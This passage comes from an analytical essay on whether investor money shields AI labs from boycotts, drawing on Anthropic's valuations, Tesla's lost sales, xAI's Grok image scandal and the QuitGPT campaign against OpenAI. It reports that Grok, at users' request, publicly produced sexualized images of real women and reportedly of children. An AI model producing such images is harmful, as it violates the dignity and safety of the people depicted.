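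Investors talked in more ordinary terms when Anthropic listed. Brad Gerstner of Altimeter Capital, who had asked for $5 billion of the shares, called the listing one of the best ways to invest in AI applications, WGCU reported. Gavin Ezekowitz of BFA Global Investors told the journalist Andrew Moran that many investors expected Anthropic to win a large share of the opportunity. Neither mentioned AGI in these remarks. Anthropic, as the seller, did claim in its prospectus that AI would transform the economy more than industrialisation or electricity had.

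Some buyers may have wanted to own what everyone else was buying. In August 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that investors as a whole were "overexcited about AI" (Dotan, Renbarger and Weber, 2025, *Let it Ride or Abandon Ship?*). Demand for Anthropic's $65 billion funding round in May 2026 was so intense that people feared financial trickery by those trying to profit from it, according to Fortune (2026). The model leaves out this kind of demand. A price that depends on enthusiasm could barely react to bad news for months and then fall sharply when investors become nervous, even if *N*, *p* and *W* have hardly changed.

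### Prices that follow revenue

Investors also pay close attention to sales. The table below divides Anthropic's valuation by its run-rate revenue, which is the revenue of a recent month or quarter scaled up to a full year. The 2025 figures come from Shibu's *Anthropic Is Now One of the Most Valuable Startups of All Time* (2025), the February 2026 figures from AllMind AI's *What to Expect from Two of the Biggest IPOs of 2026*, and the May figures from AllMind AI's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). The November run rate is four times the third-quarter revenue of about $16.9 billion, which is Moran's nine-month figure of $33.2 billion minus the $16.3 billion Anthropic earned in the first six months.

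| Date | Valuation | Run-rate revenue | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | $61.5 billion | About $1 billion | About 62 |
| September 2025 | $183 billion | Over $5 billion | Just under 37 |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | $47 billion | 20.5 |
| November 2026 | About $1.5 trillion | About $68 billion | About 22 |

Anthropic's valuation rose to about 24 times its early-2025 level while its revenue grew even faster. If investors had cared only about a distant prize, they would have had no particular reason to pay more as sales grew. Dotan and colleagues also thought Anthropic's revenue growth justified the near-tripling of its valuation during 2025.

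The fall in the multiple from about 62 to 22 is less informative, because a start-up's multiple normally drops as it begins to earn money. In April 2024 The Information's *AI Valuations May Be Coming Down to Earth* found that investors had paid an average of 83 times projected sales for eight AI companies, while listed software companies traded at about seven times. It attributed part of a later fall in AI multiples to the companies' growth.

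Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, expected investors to rely on run-rate revenue when Anthropic and OpenAI listed. He distinguishes pricing a company, by comparing it with others on some simple measure, from valuing it, by forecasting its profits. He thought investors would price both labs, a view he restates in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (Damodaran, 2026).

If investors valued labs at a multiple of current revenue, that would weaken the claim that investor money insulates them. At 22 times revenue, a lab that loses 10% of its revenue also loses 10% of its valuation, as a restaurant chain might. The loss could be larger, because investors usually pay a higher multiple for faster growth. If a boycott cut revenue by 10% and slower growth reduced the multiple from 22 to 20, the valuation would fall by 18%.

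Anthropic's price at listing can also look fairly ordinary if its revenue keeps growing. The price depended on a forecast of $190–200 billion in revenue for 2028, according to Euronext's *Exclusive-Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast*, a Reuters story. A valuation of $1.5 trillion is nearly eight times that forecast, and listed software companies were valued at about seven times revenue in 2024. The comparison favors Anthropic because it uses revenue two years ahead and assumes that sales will almost triple. But investors who believed the forecast could buy the shares without believing in AGI.

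Other comparisons also suggest that investors are paying for a prize beyond current sales. Around mid-2026, OpenAI was valued at about 34 times its revenue and Anthropic at 20.5 times, according to INDmoney's *Anthropic IPO Watch*, even though Fortune reported that OpenAI had weaker finances and less demand for its shares. Part of the gap comes from accounting, because Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through cloud platforms such as Amazon's, while OpenAI counts only what it keeps after paying Microsoft.

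The research firm PitchBook scored OpenAI, Anthropic and the data company Databricks on five measures of business quality, including how much revenue they earned for each dollar they had raised. In Morningstar's *Which of the 3 Giant AI IPOs Should You Buy?*, OpenAI has the highest valuation, $840 billion, and the lowest score. Databricks has the highest score and a valuation of $134 billion. These results are consistent with investors paying for something other than the present business, but they cover only three companies and depend on the measures and weights PitchBook chose.

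The two sets of evidence could be consistent if investors treat sales as a sign of which lab is winning. Rapid growth suggests that a lab's models are better than its competitors', so it can raise investors' estimate of *p* as well as *N*. The effect of a boycott would then depend on why investors thought sales had fallen. They might ignore a fall caused by a political quarrel but worry if customers left for a better model, even if the lost revenue were the same. The figures in the table are no test of this, because Anthropic's sales rose throughout the period.

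### What independent valuations imply

Damodaran also made his own forecast of Anthropic's profits, assuming that its yearly revenue would approach $1 trillion by 2036, that it would invest one dollar for every three dollars of additional revenue, and that it would keep 27.5% of revenue as operating profit. Using a discount rate of 9.74% a year, he valued the company at $1.475 trillion. No company has ever had $1 trillion of revenue in a year, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* points out, and Amazon and Walmart each take in about $700–750 billion.

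Damodaran's forecast contains no separate prize for reaching AGI. According to Mint's *Anthropic IPO mega valuation*, he expects the most powerful models to replace some well-paid office workers, which would create a market of $5 trillion or more. The line between the ordinary business and the prize is therefore partly a matter of definition. If *N* means Anthropic's business at its present size, it is worth roughly $70 billion, given annual revenue of $68 billion, the 10% adjusted margin Anthropic reported for the first half of 2026 and Damodaran's discount rate. At his long-run margin of 27.5%, it is worth about $190 billion. Both estimates ignore tax and any growth, but at least 85% of a $1.5 trillion valuation probably depends on growth that has not happened yet.

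This supports premise 4 without relying on AGI. If a boycott removed 10% of Anthropic's revenue for one year and the customers then returned, Anthropic would lose about $7 billion in sales, less than 0.5% of Damodaran's valuation. If those customers never returned and Anthropic was still 10% smaller in 2036, the loss would be at least twenty times as large. Any company that investors value for rapid growth has some protection from a temporary boycott, but much less from one that permanently reduces its growth.

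Such a change is more likely if a large customer leaves. Anthropic's five biggest customers provide 25% of its revenue, an average of 5% each, so losing one of them could do more damage than losing a very large number of individual subscribers.

Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power make a lasting shortfall in sales more dangerous. Damodaran treats them as almost $500 billion of debt, according to Asianet Newsable. If a company has assets worth $1.85 trillion and owes $500 billion, $1.35 trillion is left for its shareholders. If the assets then lose 10% of their value, the debt stays the same and shareholders lose almost 14%.

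The forecast also allows for political hostility. Damodaran first estimated an operating margin of 32.5%, then subtracted five percentage points for the burden of regulation. On $1 trillion of revenue, that is $50 billion a year, more than Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. He later assumed heavier regulation and more expensive data centres and computing, which lowered his valuation by roughly $100 billion. He had noted in October that local opposition could make data centres more expensive. His revision shows how public hostility can lower a lab's valuation even if the lab loses no customers.

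By Damodaran's method, a lab that takes longer to grow also needs more revenue to justify its price. In August 2026 he calculated that a $2 trillion valuation would require Anthropic to reach about $1.2 trillion of yearly revenue within ten years, or nearly $2 trillion if it took 15 years, according to Asianet Newsable's *‘Dean Of Valuation’ Aswath Damodaran Says AI Has Reached Its ‘Bar Mitzvah’*. The slowdown some campaigners want would therefore be expensive for a lab's shareholders, even if its rivals slowed down too.

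These figures are rough. In Damodaran's worst case, with revenue of only $200 billion in 2036, Anthropic is worth minus $373 billion, and in his best case it is worth $4.04 trillion. Readers who responded to him tended to think he had been too generous, and their estimates centred nearer $1 trillion, according to NDTV Profit's *'You Are Not Entitled To...'*. Phalippou (2026), another finance professor, rejected the whole exercise in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*. He argued that such forecasts may work for an electricity utility, but that nobody knows what the AI industry will look like in five years, and that the assumptions matter much more than the mathematics. If he is right, investors can't calculate what a boycott does to a lab's value either, and their reaction may depend more on mood than on any version of *V* = *N* + *pW*.

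### Tesla in 2025

Tesla suggests that this kind of insulation doesn't depend on private ownership. The company is publicly traded, and many drivers turned against it because of its chief executive, Elon Musk. But investors valued it largely for technology it had yet to deliver on a large scale, especially self-driving cars.

Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, gave about $300 million to Republican campaigns in the 2024 election and then ran the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency. Democrats had been Tesla's best customers. In NBC polls, the share of Democrats who viewed Musk negatively rose from 28% in August 2021 to 92% in March 2025.

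*The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed study of the damage, compares monthly registrations of new electric and hybrid vehicles in American counties with different shares of Democratic voters. Tesla's sales were growing faster in the more Democratic counties until October 2022, after which the pattern reversed.

Tesla sales in Democratic and Republican counties had not moved in parallel before October 2022. The usual method assumes that they would have done so afterward without Musk's politics, so the researchers made two other estimates. The first extended the earlier trend in a straight line and measured how far Tesla's later sales fell below it. The second compared Tesla with other electric and hybrid vehicles in the same counties, assuming that every lost Tesla sale went to one of these rivals.

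The two methods gave similar estimates. Between October 2022 and April 2025, Tesla lost 1 to 1.26 million American sales, equal to 67–83% of what it sold. By the first quarter of 2025, its monthly sales would have been about 150% higher without the effect. The effect also raised sales of rival electric and hybrid vehicles by 17–22%.

The exact size of the loss is uncertain. The estimate comes from a working paper that had not been peer reviewed, and CleanTechnica's *Study Showing Elon Musk Politics Cost Tesla 1 Million Sales Is Wrong* (2025) disputed it. The paper extends a trend for two and a half years, which assumes that Tesla's popularity among Democrats would have kept growing at the same pace. Its comparison with other vehicles would overstate the loss if rivals' new models happened to appeal more to Democrats. The estimate also includes everyone who avoided Tesla because of Musk, not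 only those who joined a boycott. But even half the estimated loss would be far larger than most campaigns could hope to cause.

Tesla's shares lost roughly half their value between mid-December 2024 and early April 2025, then recovered the whole loss by December. Damodaran calculated that to justify the price at that point, investors had to believe Tesla's revenue would reach at least $2.2 trillion a year by 2030, according to Blockworks' *The incredible, incomprehensible, possibly impossible world of trillion-dollar tech valuations*. That is about three times the 2026 revenue of Amazon or Walmart. Investors who expected anything close to it were not thinking mainly about lost car sales. If Tesla would have made $4,000 in profit on each lost sale, those sales cost it $4–5 billion over the whole period, or roughly 0.4–0.5% of a $1 trillion valuation.

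The recovery suggests that a distant prize can protect a company's share price from lost sales even when its shares trade every day. An AI lab that withstands a boycott may therefore do so because of how investors value it, whether it is private or listed. A private lab may keep much of this protection after it lists.

The fall in early 2025 is harder to interpret because the whole market dropped sharply that spring, and investors may also have lost some confidence in Tesla's technology or worried that Musk was neglecting the company. *Elon Musk's 'polarizing and partisan actions' may have cost Tesla* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that investors pleaded with Musk early in the year to step back from his work for Trump. If the insulation claim is right, we should see this kind of shareholder pressure at a listed consumer firm, but these investors could have been trying to protect the prize as much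 as car sales.

Lost sales could also be less serious for Tesla than for a lab. Tesla's lost sales mostly benefited other car makers, which were not necessarily its main competitors in self-driving. Customers who leave one lab's chatbot may instead help pay for a direct rival's next model, which would lower the first lab's chance of winning both by reducing its revenue and by funding its rival. And Tesla did not have to sell new shares while its share price was low, as a lab that spends more than it earns might.

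## Private funding rounds and two consumer backlashes of 2026

Tesla's shareholders could sell on any trading day, and in early 2025 enough of them did to halve the share price. Investors in a private lab can rarely do this, and the insulation claim's premise about private capital depends on that difference. Two episodes in early 2026 help test the premise. xAI and OpenAI, both still private, each faced a backlash around the time it was raising money. Both got the money, and both changed something their critics had complained about.

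### How a private round sets a price

When a listed company gets into trouble, thousands of investors react within minutes and move its share price. A private company chooses when to sell shares, and usually agrees on a price with one or a few large investors, who study its accounts and bargain over the terms. Smaller investors then decide whether to join at that price, which stands until the next round.

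OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) gives the company's pre-money valuation on 27 February as $730 billion. On 31 March, OpenAI (2026) announced that investors had committed $122 billion, which added to the earlier figure gives a post-money valuation of $852 billion. The next official price, $1.25 trillion, came in November, according to Nairametrics. If a scandal had broken in May and faded by September, it might have left no trace in OpenAI's official valuation.

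Private rounds also give pessimists little influence over the price. Investors who think a listed company is overpriced can sell their shares, or bet against it by borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later. Investors who think a private lab is overpriced can usually only decline to buy, and their doubts don't affect the price if the lab finds enough enthusiasts to fill the round.

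Investors in private rounds usually buy preferred shares. If the company is sold or closes, they get their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. Suppose an investor pays $1 billion for 1% of a lab, which values the lab at $100 billion. If a competitor then buys the lab for $40 billion after a scandal, an ordinary 1% stake would bring in $400 million, but the preferred investor can take back the full $1 billion, leaving less for founders and staff. An investor with this protection has less reason to press managers to end a scandal quickly.

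The protection is limited because preferred shares normally turn into ordinary ones when a company goes public. It was therefore probably worth less to investors in OpenAI, which was already preparing to go public, than to investors in a typical start-up. Labs seldom publish such terms, so outsiders can't tell how much protection investors have. Silberling (2026) noted in *xAI says it raised $20B in Series E funding* that xAI had not disclosed whether its new investors were buying shares or lending money.

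Between funding rounds, the best guide to a private lab's price is the secondary market, where staff and early investors sell shares they already own. Business Insider's *OpenAI has seen a 'resurgence' of interest in secondary markets* describes this market as fragmented and illiquid, so owners may struggle to find a buyer, and treats its valuations as estimates. Garfinkle (2026), in *To get into Anthropic right now, you need at least $25 million*, reported that buyers of OpenAI shares in September could start with $500,000 to $1 million.

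The labs also control much of this trade. OpenAI and Anthropic shareholders need the company's permission to sell, according to Oninvest's *Investors lost interest in OpenAI shares on the secondary market*, citing Bloomberg. Some get around the rule by putting their shares into a separate company and selling stakes in that company. OpenAI has warned that such deals break its transfer restrictions and could leave the buyer with nothing. An investor who wants to sell after a scandal may therefore need permission from the managers whose conduct caused it.

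A private lab has no daily share price, but bad news about it can also affect its partners' share prices. SiliconANGLE's *Chip stocks drop on report OpenAI missed ChatGPT growth targets* (2026) reports that Nvidia's shares fell more than 3% and the chipmaker AMD's fell 11% on 28 April 2026, after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed its growth targets. But the Journal's report was about sales, and Nvidia and AMD have many other customers, so a consumer boycott would probably affect their shares too little to detect.

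### Money that investors supply

King found that free cash flow, which companies earned from their business, slightly softened the effect of a boycott. Much of an AI lab's spare money comes from investors instead. Customers can reduce a company's earnings by buying less, but they can't directly reduce the money a lab has already raised. Once the lab has spent that money, only investors or lenders can replace it unless the lab becomes profitable. Raised money therefore protects a lab from customers better than earned money does, but leaves it more exposed to investors.

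A lab with cash reserves of *C* that burns *b* a month can last *C*/*b* months. If it needs *r* months to arrange a new round, it can afford to ignore investors' opinions for about

*C*/*b* − *r* months.

Suppose a lab has $60 billion, burns $4 billion a month and needs six months to raise more. Its money will last 15 months, so its managers have little need to please new investors for the first nine. A boycott that costs the lab $50 million a month shortens the 15 months by less than a week. But if the boycott makes investors so hesitant that the next round takes nine months to arrange, the lab has to start raising money three months earlier.

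Not all the money in a funding announcement is available at once. OpenAI described its $122 billion as "committed capital". Amazon had agreed to invest $50 billion of it, $35 billion of which depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). At most $87 billion was unconditional. Investors generally can't take back money once they have paid it, so a lab is least exposed to their displeasure just after it receives the money and becomes more exposed as it spends it.

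### Grok's sexualized images and xAI's $20 billion

xAI's chatbot, Grok, answers posts on X, the social network that xAI also owned. In late December 2025 X users were asking it to alter photographs of real people, mostly women, to show them in bikinis or transparent clothing, and Grok replied publicly with the pictures. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week of 25 December to 1 January. It found that 53% of the images contained people in "minimal attire", Computer Weekly reported, and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. There were also reports of sexualized images of children.

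xAI (2026) announced on 6 January that it had raised $20 billion, well above its target of $15 billion. The investors included the fund manager Fidelity, the Qatar Investment Authority and two strategic investors, Nvidia and Cisco. xAI listed its image generator, Grok Imagine, among the achievements of the past year and did not mention the scandal.

The table lists the funding round alongside the steps that X and governments took. The dates of the first contact between X and Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, come from the law firm Crowell & Moring.

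| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 December – 1 January | AI Forensics' sample already contains many sexualized images |
| 4 January | X warns that it will punish users who make illegal content with Grok |
| 5 January | Ofcom raises its concerns with X and sets a deadline of 9 January |
| 6 January | xAI announces its $20 billion round |
| 9 January | xAI limits image generation on X to paying users |
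| 10–11 January | Indonesia blocks Grok, followed by Malaysia |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| By 15 January | X says it has stopped Grok from putting real people in revealing clothing |
| 2 February | SpaceX buys xAI |

xAI's investors probably decided to invest before they could know how serious the scandal would become. Investors normally spend weeks negotiating a deal of this size, and on 6 January the scandal was less than two weeks old. Indonesia and Malaysia had not yet blocked Grok, and Ofcom had not opened its investigation. The round is therefore weak evidence that the investors did not care about the scandal. At most, it shows that too few of them pulled out in the last days to keep xAI from beating its target.

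Later evidence also weakly suggests that investors stayed calm. The research firm Sacra puts xAI's valuation in the January round at $230 billion and cites a Reuters report that SpaceX paid $250 billion for the company on 2 February. No independent buyer tested this apparent rise of almost 9% during the worst month of the scandal, because Musk ran both companies and SpaceX paid in its own shares. If the $230 billion excluded the $20 billion of new money, the valuation had not risen at all. The Saudi company Humain also put $3 billion into the round. Nairametrics dates that investment to February, after the scandal had spread to several countries, but Humain may have promised the money earlier.

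Customers had little power over xAI. Sacra estimates that at the end of 2025 the company had revenue of about $500 million a year, excluding X's advertising. If all the customers providing that revenue had left for a year, xAI would have lost the equivalent of about 2.5% of the money it had just raised.

Governments could do much more, because they could block Grok or X across a whole country. X at first only warned its users. It limited image generation to paying users on the day of Ofcom's deadline, and the British prime minister's office objected that this turned the making of unlawful images into a "premium service", according to Claims Journal's *Musk's X Probed by UK Over Grok's Thousands of Sexualized Images* (2026). The Week's *Why X could face UK ban over Grok deepfake nudes* reports that officials said the limit proved X could act quickly when it wanted to, and raises the possibility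 that Ofcom would recommend suspending access to X altogether. X announced the stricter limits within three days of the start of the formal investigation.

The way X applied these limits also suggests that it was mainly worried about the law. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), they involved geo-blocking, which makes a feature unavailable in particular places. A company that mainly feared for its image would have had less reason to vary the rule by country, because people everywhere could read about the pictures. On 15 January, despite these changes, people in Britain, France and Belgium could reportedly still produce images of real people in swimwear. Ofcom (2026) welcomed X's measures that day but kept its investigation open.

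Public outrage still mattered because it gave officials a reason to hurry. xAI's disruption cost was high, because it could lose entire national markets, and its concession cost was low, because it only had to restrict one feature. Luders's table would predict a concession from any company in this position. The new $20 billion could not change that, because xAI still needed permission to operate in Britain.

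### The QuitGPT boycott

On 27 February 2026 Anthropic lost its contract with the Pentagon because it would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, and set out the terms the next day. A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel ChatGPT and recommended rivals, including Claude and Google's Gemini.

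QuitGPT based its strategy on OpenAI's finances. In a statement quoted by Common Dreams, a progressive news site, the campaign called ChatGPT's lead "fragile" because the chatbot was losing market share and OpenAI was losing three times more than it earned. "We can push OpenAI over the edge," it wrote. This argument, like the opposing claim, is based on the idea that cash burn is a weakness.

The first reaction was dramatic. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, used data from the market research firm Sensor Tower. American users uninstalled the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on Saturday 28 February as on the day before. One-star reviews rose 775%. Other measures moved much less:

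| ChatGPT measure | Comparison | Change |
|---|---|---|
| US uninstalls, 28 February | Previous day | +295% |
| US daily app users, 28 February | Previous day | −13% |
| US daily app users | Previous week | −2% |
| US website visits, 1 March | Previous week | −17% |
| Worldwide daily app users, 2 March | Previous day | +3% |

Lee doesn't give the number of uninstalls, so even a fourfold rise could involve a small share of ChatGPT's users. Many people use ChatGPT for work or study, which probably explains some of the fall on a Saturday. The weekend may also have affected the 17% fall in website visits, since Lee's earlier figure is from Monday 23 February and 1 March was a Sunday.

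Claude reached the top of Apple's US App Store on the Saturday, and on 2 March it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. But Claude was already gaining popularity. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, it ranked 42nd before Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements in February and had been in the top ten since then. Lee's ranking, however, puts Claude more than 20 places lower on 22 February than on the weekend of the boycott, in which case the Pentagon dispute would explain more of the rise. Even after the surge, ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times as large as Claude's.

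QuitGPT first claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken action. Farrant's *'Cancel ChatGPT': AI boycott surges after OpenAI-Pentagon military deal* explains that this figure included people who had shared boycott messages or signed up on the campaign's website. But Common Dreams described all of them as people who had cancelled or stopped using ChatGPT. Within days the claim had grown to 2.5 million. According to FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*, that count included cancelled subscriptions, pledges and social media posts.

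Even if all 2.5 million had left, ChatGPT would have lost only about 0.3% of its 900 million weekly users. If all of them had been among its 50 million subscribers and paid $20 a month, OpenAI would have lost $50 million a month, or 2.5% of its monthly revenue of $2 billion. Over a year that comes to $600 million, about half a percent of the money investors committed that spring. The real loss was almost certainly smaller, since many of those who took action had only signed a pledge or shared a post.

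### Use and revenue after the boycott

People continued to uninstall ChatGPT at a high rate for some weeks. Uninstalls were 413% higher in March than a year earlier and 132% higher in April, according to Sensor Tower figures in The Verge's *ChatGPT downloads are slowing*. Some of that rise would be expected because ChatGPT had more users, with monthly users up 168% from a year earlier in January and 78% in April. Uninstalls per user were therefore up about 30% in April (2.32 divided by 1.78). If user growth in March was between the January and April rates, uninstalls per user that month were roughly two to three times as high as a year earlier. So the boycott may have had a real effect in March, most of which had faded by April.

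User growth began slowing before the campaign, so the slowdown is harder to blame on it. Fortune (2026) reported at the start of February that visits to ChatGPT's website had fallen 5.6% in December, while visits to Gemini's had risen 28%. OpenAI had also missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI falls short of revenue and user targets*.

OpenAI also missed several monthly sales targets in early 2026 after Anthropic gained ground in coding and among business customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. Subscribers were leaving too, though the report does not give their reasons. Altman and OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, called the report "ridiculous" and denied disagreeing about how much computing power to buy.

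OpenAI's announcements don't show how many subscribers it lost to the boycott. On 27 February, before the backlash, it reported "more than 50 million" consumer subscribers and expected January and February to be its best months ever for new ones. On 31 March it reported "over 50 million". Growth may have stopped in March, or OpenAI may have repeated a round number. By then, more than 40% of its revenue came from businesses, while QuitGPT was mainly asking individuals to leave.

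### What OpenAI's investors did

On 27 February, the day before the jump in uninstalls, OpenAI announced $110 billion of investment, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. Bloomberg reported that the financing had been in preparation for months. OpenAI closed the round at the end of March, but it had agreed about nine-tenths of the money before the boycott began. The three investors stayed in through a month of bad publicity, but that doesn't show whether they would have signed a new deal on the same terms. Each also had business reasons to stay.

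The remaining $12 billion is more informative. OpenAI had said in February that it expected financial investors to join later, and those who did had the chance to see the boycott first. Individuals investing through their banks provided more than $3 billion of the money. The new investors accepted the price agreed in February. However, some may have committed before 28 February, and because the price was fixed, it doesn't show whether the others would have preferred a discount.

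Taking part in a round is also weak evidence of enthusiasm, because existing investors who buy nothing end up with a smaller percentage of the company and may offend the founders. According to Oninvest, some investors therefore join the round and later sell part of their stake on the secondary market.

In late March, OpenAI shares were selling badly on the secondary market. About six large investors asked the trading platform Next Round Capital to sell roughly $600 million of them. A year earlier, buyers would have taken shares like these within days. The platform contacted hundreds of institutions and found no buyer, although buyers told it they had $2 billion ready to invest in Anthropic.

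Traders gave explanations other than the boycott, despite its timing. They saw more room for Anthropic's price to rise because it was then valued at $380 billion, less than half as much as OpenAI. Dave McClure, whose firm buys shares in private companies, did not mention QuitGPT or the Pentagon when he told Business Insider that OpenAI had suffered from slower growth, executives who were ill or leaving, Anthropic's progress and a lawsuit by Musk.

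Demand recovered when OpenAI released stronger models. In July its shares traded on the secondary market at a valuation of $933 billion, 20% higher than three months before, which implies a valuation of about $780 billion in April. That was about 9% below the valuation investors had just agreed to in the funding round. The discount suggests that OpenAI's share price might have fallen that spring if the company had been publicly listed. However, much of the fall would probably have reflected competition, and demand recovered even though OpenAI had not ended its work for the Pentagon.

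QuitGPT could have contributed indirectly to OpenAI's missed sales targets by sending customers to Anthropic. Claude's revenue from in-app subscriptions rose 28% on 27 February and another 25% the next day. But Anthropic earned much less from these subscriptions than from its sales to companies, which had caused OpenAI to miss the targets.

### Why OpenAI changed its contract

OpenAI's original agreement barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Critics saw a gap in this wording because the government can buy location records, browsing histories and financial data from brokers without treating them as private. On 2 March, three days after the deal, OpenAI announced additional wording. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the new terms prohibit intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with data bought from brokers.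 Military intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Altman himself had approached the Pentagon to rework the contract, and that the two sides had not yet signed the new language. The Intercept (2026) was sceptical, writing that OpenAI's muddled messages that week raised more questions about how far it would go for the government. The ban covers only "intentional" surveillance and applies "consistent with applicable laws", so its effect depends partly on how officials interpret those words.

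Lost revenue can hardly have forced this change. Only three days had passed, so few cancelled subscriptions could have affected OpenAI's accounts, and its backers had just promised it $110 billion. Managers may have feared larger losses later, but the reason Altman gave was that rushing out the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". This fits King's finding that bad press can influence managers directly.

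Altman first wrote those words in a post to employees, who may have been a more important audience than customers. TechRadar reported that OpenAI researcher Noam Brown publicly said the original language had left "legitimate questions unanswered". Townhall mentions almost 500 employees who signed on during the dispute, a combined total for OpenAI and Google. Under the earlier model, losing researchers could harm a lab more than losing subscribers. Still, no public account establishes that the threat of resignations changed Altman's mind.

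None of these accounts mentions pressure from investors, but a private lab's large shareholders can press its chief executive without anyone else knowing. Even if investors applied no pressure, it would not follow that private funding made OpenAI ignore its critics. OpenAI revised its terms within three days, while only 15% of the listed companies in Li's sample reversed course. This comparison overstates OpenAI's concession, because the company amended the agreement that QuitGPT objected to but did not cancel it.

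The amendment also did the lab little harm. The Pentagon accepted it and told Axios that the dispute had never been about mass surveillance. Pulling out could have done the lab much more harm, judging by what happened to Anthropic. Anthropic lost a contract worth up to $200 million, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate it a "supply-chain risk", a label the government normally applies to companies with ties to foreign adversaries.

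## What cloud, chip and other strategic investors want from a lab

Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank supplied about nine-tenths of the $122 billion OpenAI raised in early 2026, and all three remained investors through the QuitGPT boycott. According to the third premise of the insulation claim, strategic investors have little wish to leave a lab over a scandal because they make money from their own business with it. Their contracts largely support this. But the same business gives investors leverage over the labs, which Microsoft used against OpenAI's board in 2023.

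### What each investor gains

| Investor | Labs it backs | Gains besides a return on its shares |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | OpenAI, Anthropic | Cloud sales, a large user for its own AI chips, models to resell and to use in its products |
| Google | Anthropic | Cloud sales, a large user for its own AI chips, fees for reselling Claude |
| Microsoft | OpenAI, Anthropic | Cloud sales, models to resell and to use in its products |
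| Nvidia | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI | Chip orders |
| SoftBank | OpenAI | Business for its chip and data-centre companies |
| State-backed Gulf investors | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI | Expertise and data centres for a national AI industry |

Amazon's deal with OpenAI shows how much an investor can get in return. OpenAI agreed to expand its contracts with Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services, which could total $100 billion over eight years, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. Amazon announced that OpenAI would also use two gigawatts of computing on Trainium, Amazon's alternative to Nvidia's chips, and help develop custom models for Amazon's consumer products.

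Nvidia doesn't need an agreement of this kind because it sells chips to most of the companies that build AI data centres. More money for OpenAI tends to mean more orders for Nvidia, whichever cloud company places them.

The gains for Gulf investors are partly political, because their governments want industries that can outlast oil. Nairametrics reported that Humain, a state-backed Saudi AI company, became a significant minority shareholder in xAI. Investors from the United Arab Emirates joined OpenAI's funding round in autumn 2026. Investors that answer to Gulf governments have little to fear from a consumer boycott in America or Europe.

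Most of these investors back more than one lab, which can reduce their losses from a boycott. QuitGPT urged people to move from ChatGPT to Claude, which runs largely on Amazon's computers, so Amazon could recover through Anthropic some of what it lost through OpenAI. This makes a boycott of one lab less alarming to Amazon, but it could also make Amazon more willing to favour one lab if the other became a serious liability.

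### How an investor's money comes back

Critics call some of these investments circular because the company that puts cash into a lab also gets it back. Suppose a cloud company pays $10 billion for new shares in a lab, and the lab spends all of it on the cloud company's computing. AWS kept about 39% of its sales as operating profit in the third quarter of 2026, according to Amazon (2026). At that margin, the cloud company spends $6.1 billion to supply the computing and keeps $3.9 billion. It has in effect paid $6.1 billion for $10 billion of shares, so the shares could lose 39% of their value before the deal left it worse off.

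The example overstates the benefit if the cloud company could have sold the same computing to somebody else, which was a real possibility in 2026. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) quoted Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as saying that customers were "gobbling" up computing capacity almost as fast as Amazon could install it. The benefit is also smaller if the lab would have bought from the same company without the investment.

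Anthropic's computing contracts are much larger than the investments that came with them. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the company must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, whether or not it uses the computing. The total is about four years of Anthropic's revenue at its November 2026 rate. Under the Amazon contract, Anthropic must make up any shortfall by April 2036 and can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*.

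Mint reports that Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023, while Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* puts the figure at about $18 billion. The minimum contract is therefore worth six to eight times the investment. At AWS's recent margin, the contract would bring Amazon about $43 billion in operating profit, although Anthropic is such a large customer that it has probably negotiated a discount.

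The cloud companies also resell Claude. They bill the customer, keep a fee and pass the rest to Anthropic. These sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Amazon can therefore earn money twice when a business buys Claude through AWS, first from the fee and then from Anthropic's payments for the computing that Claude uses.

Sometimes these deals involve little or no cash. Outsiders believe much of Microsoft's early investment in OpenAI consisted of cloud credits. The chipmaker Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes, which are promises to pay later, in place of rent for its chips. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that the notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter. A $1 billion note would grow to about $1.56 billion after five years.

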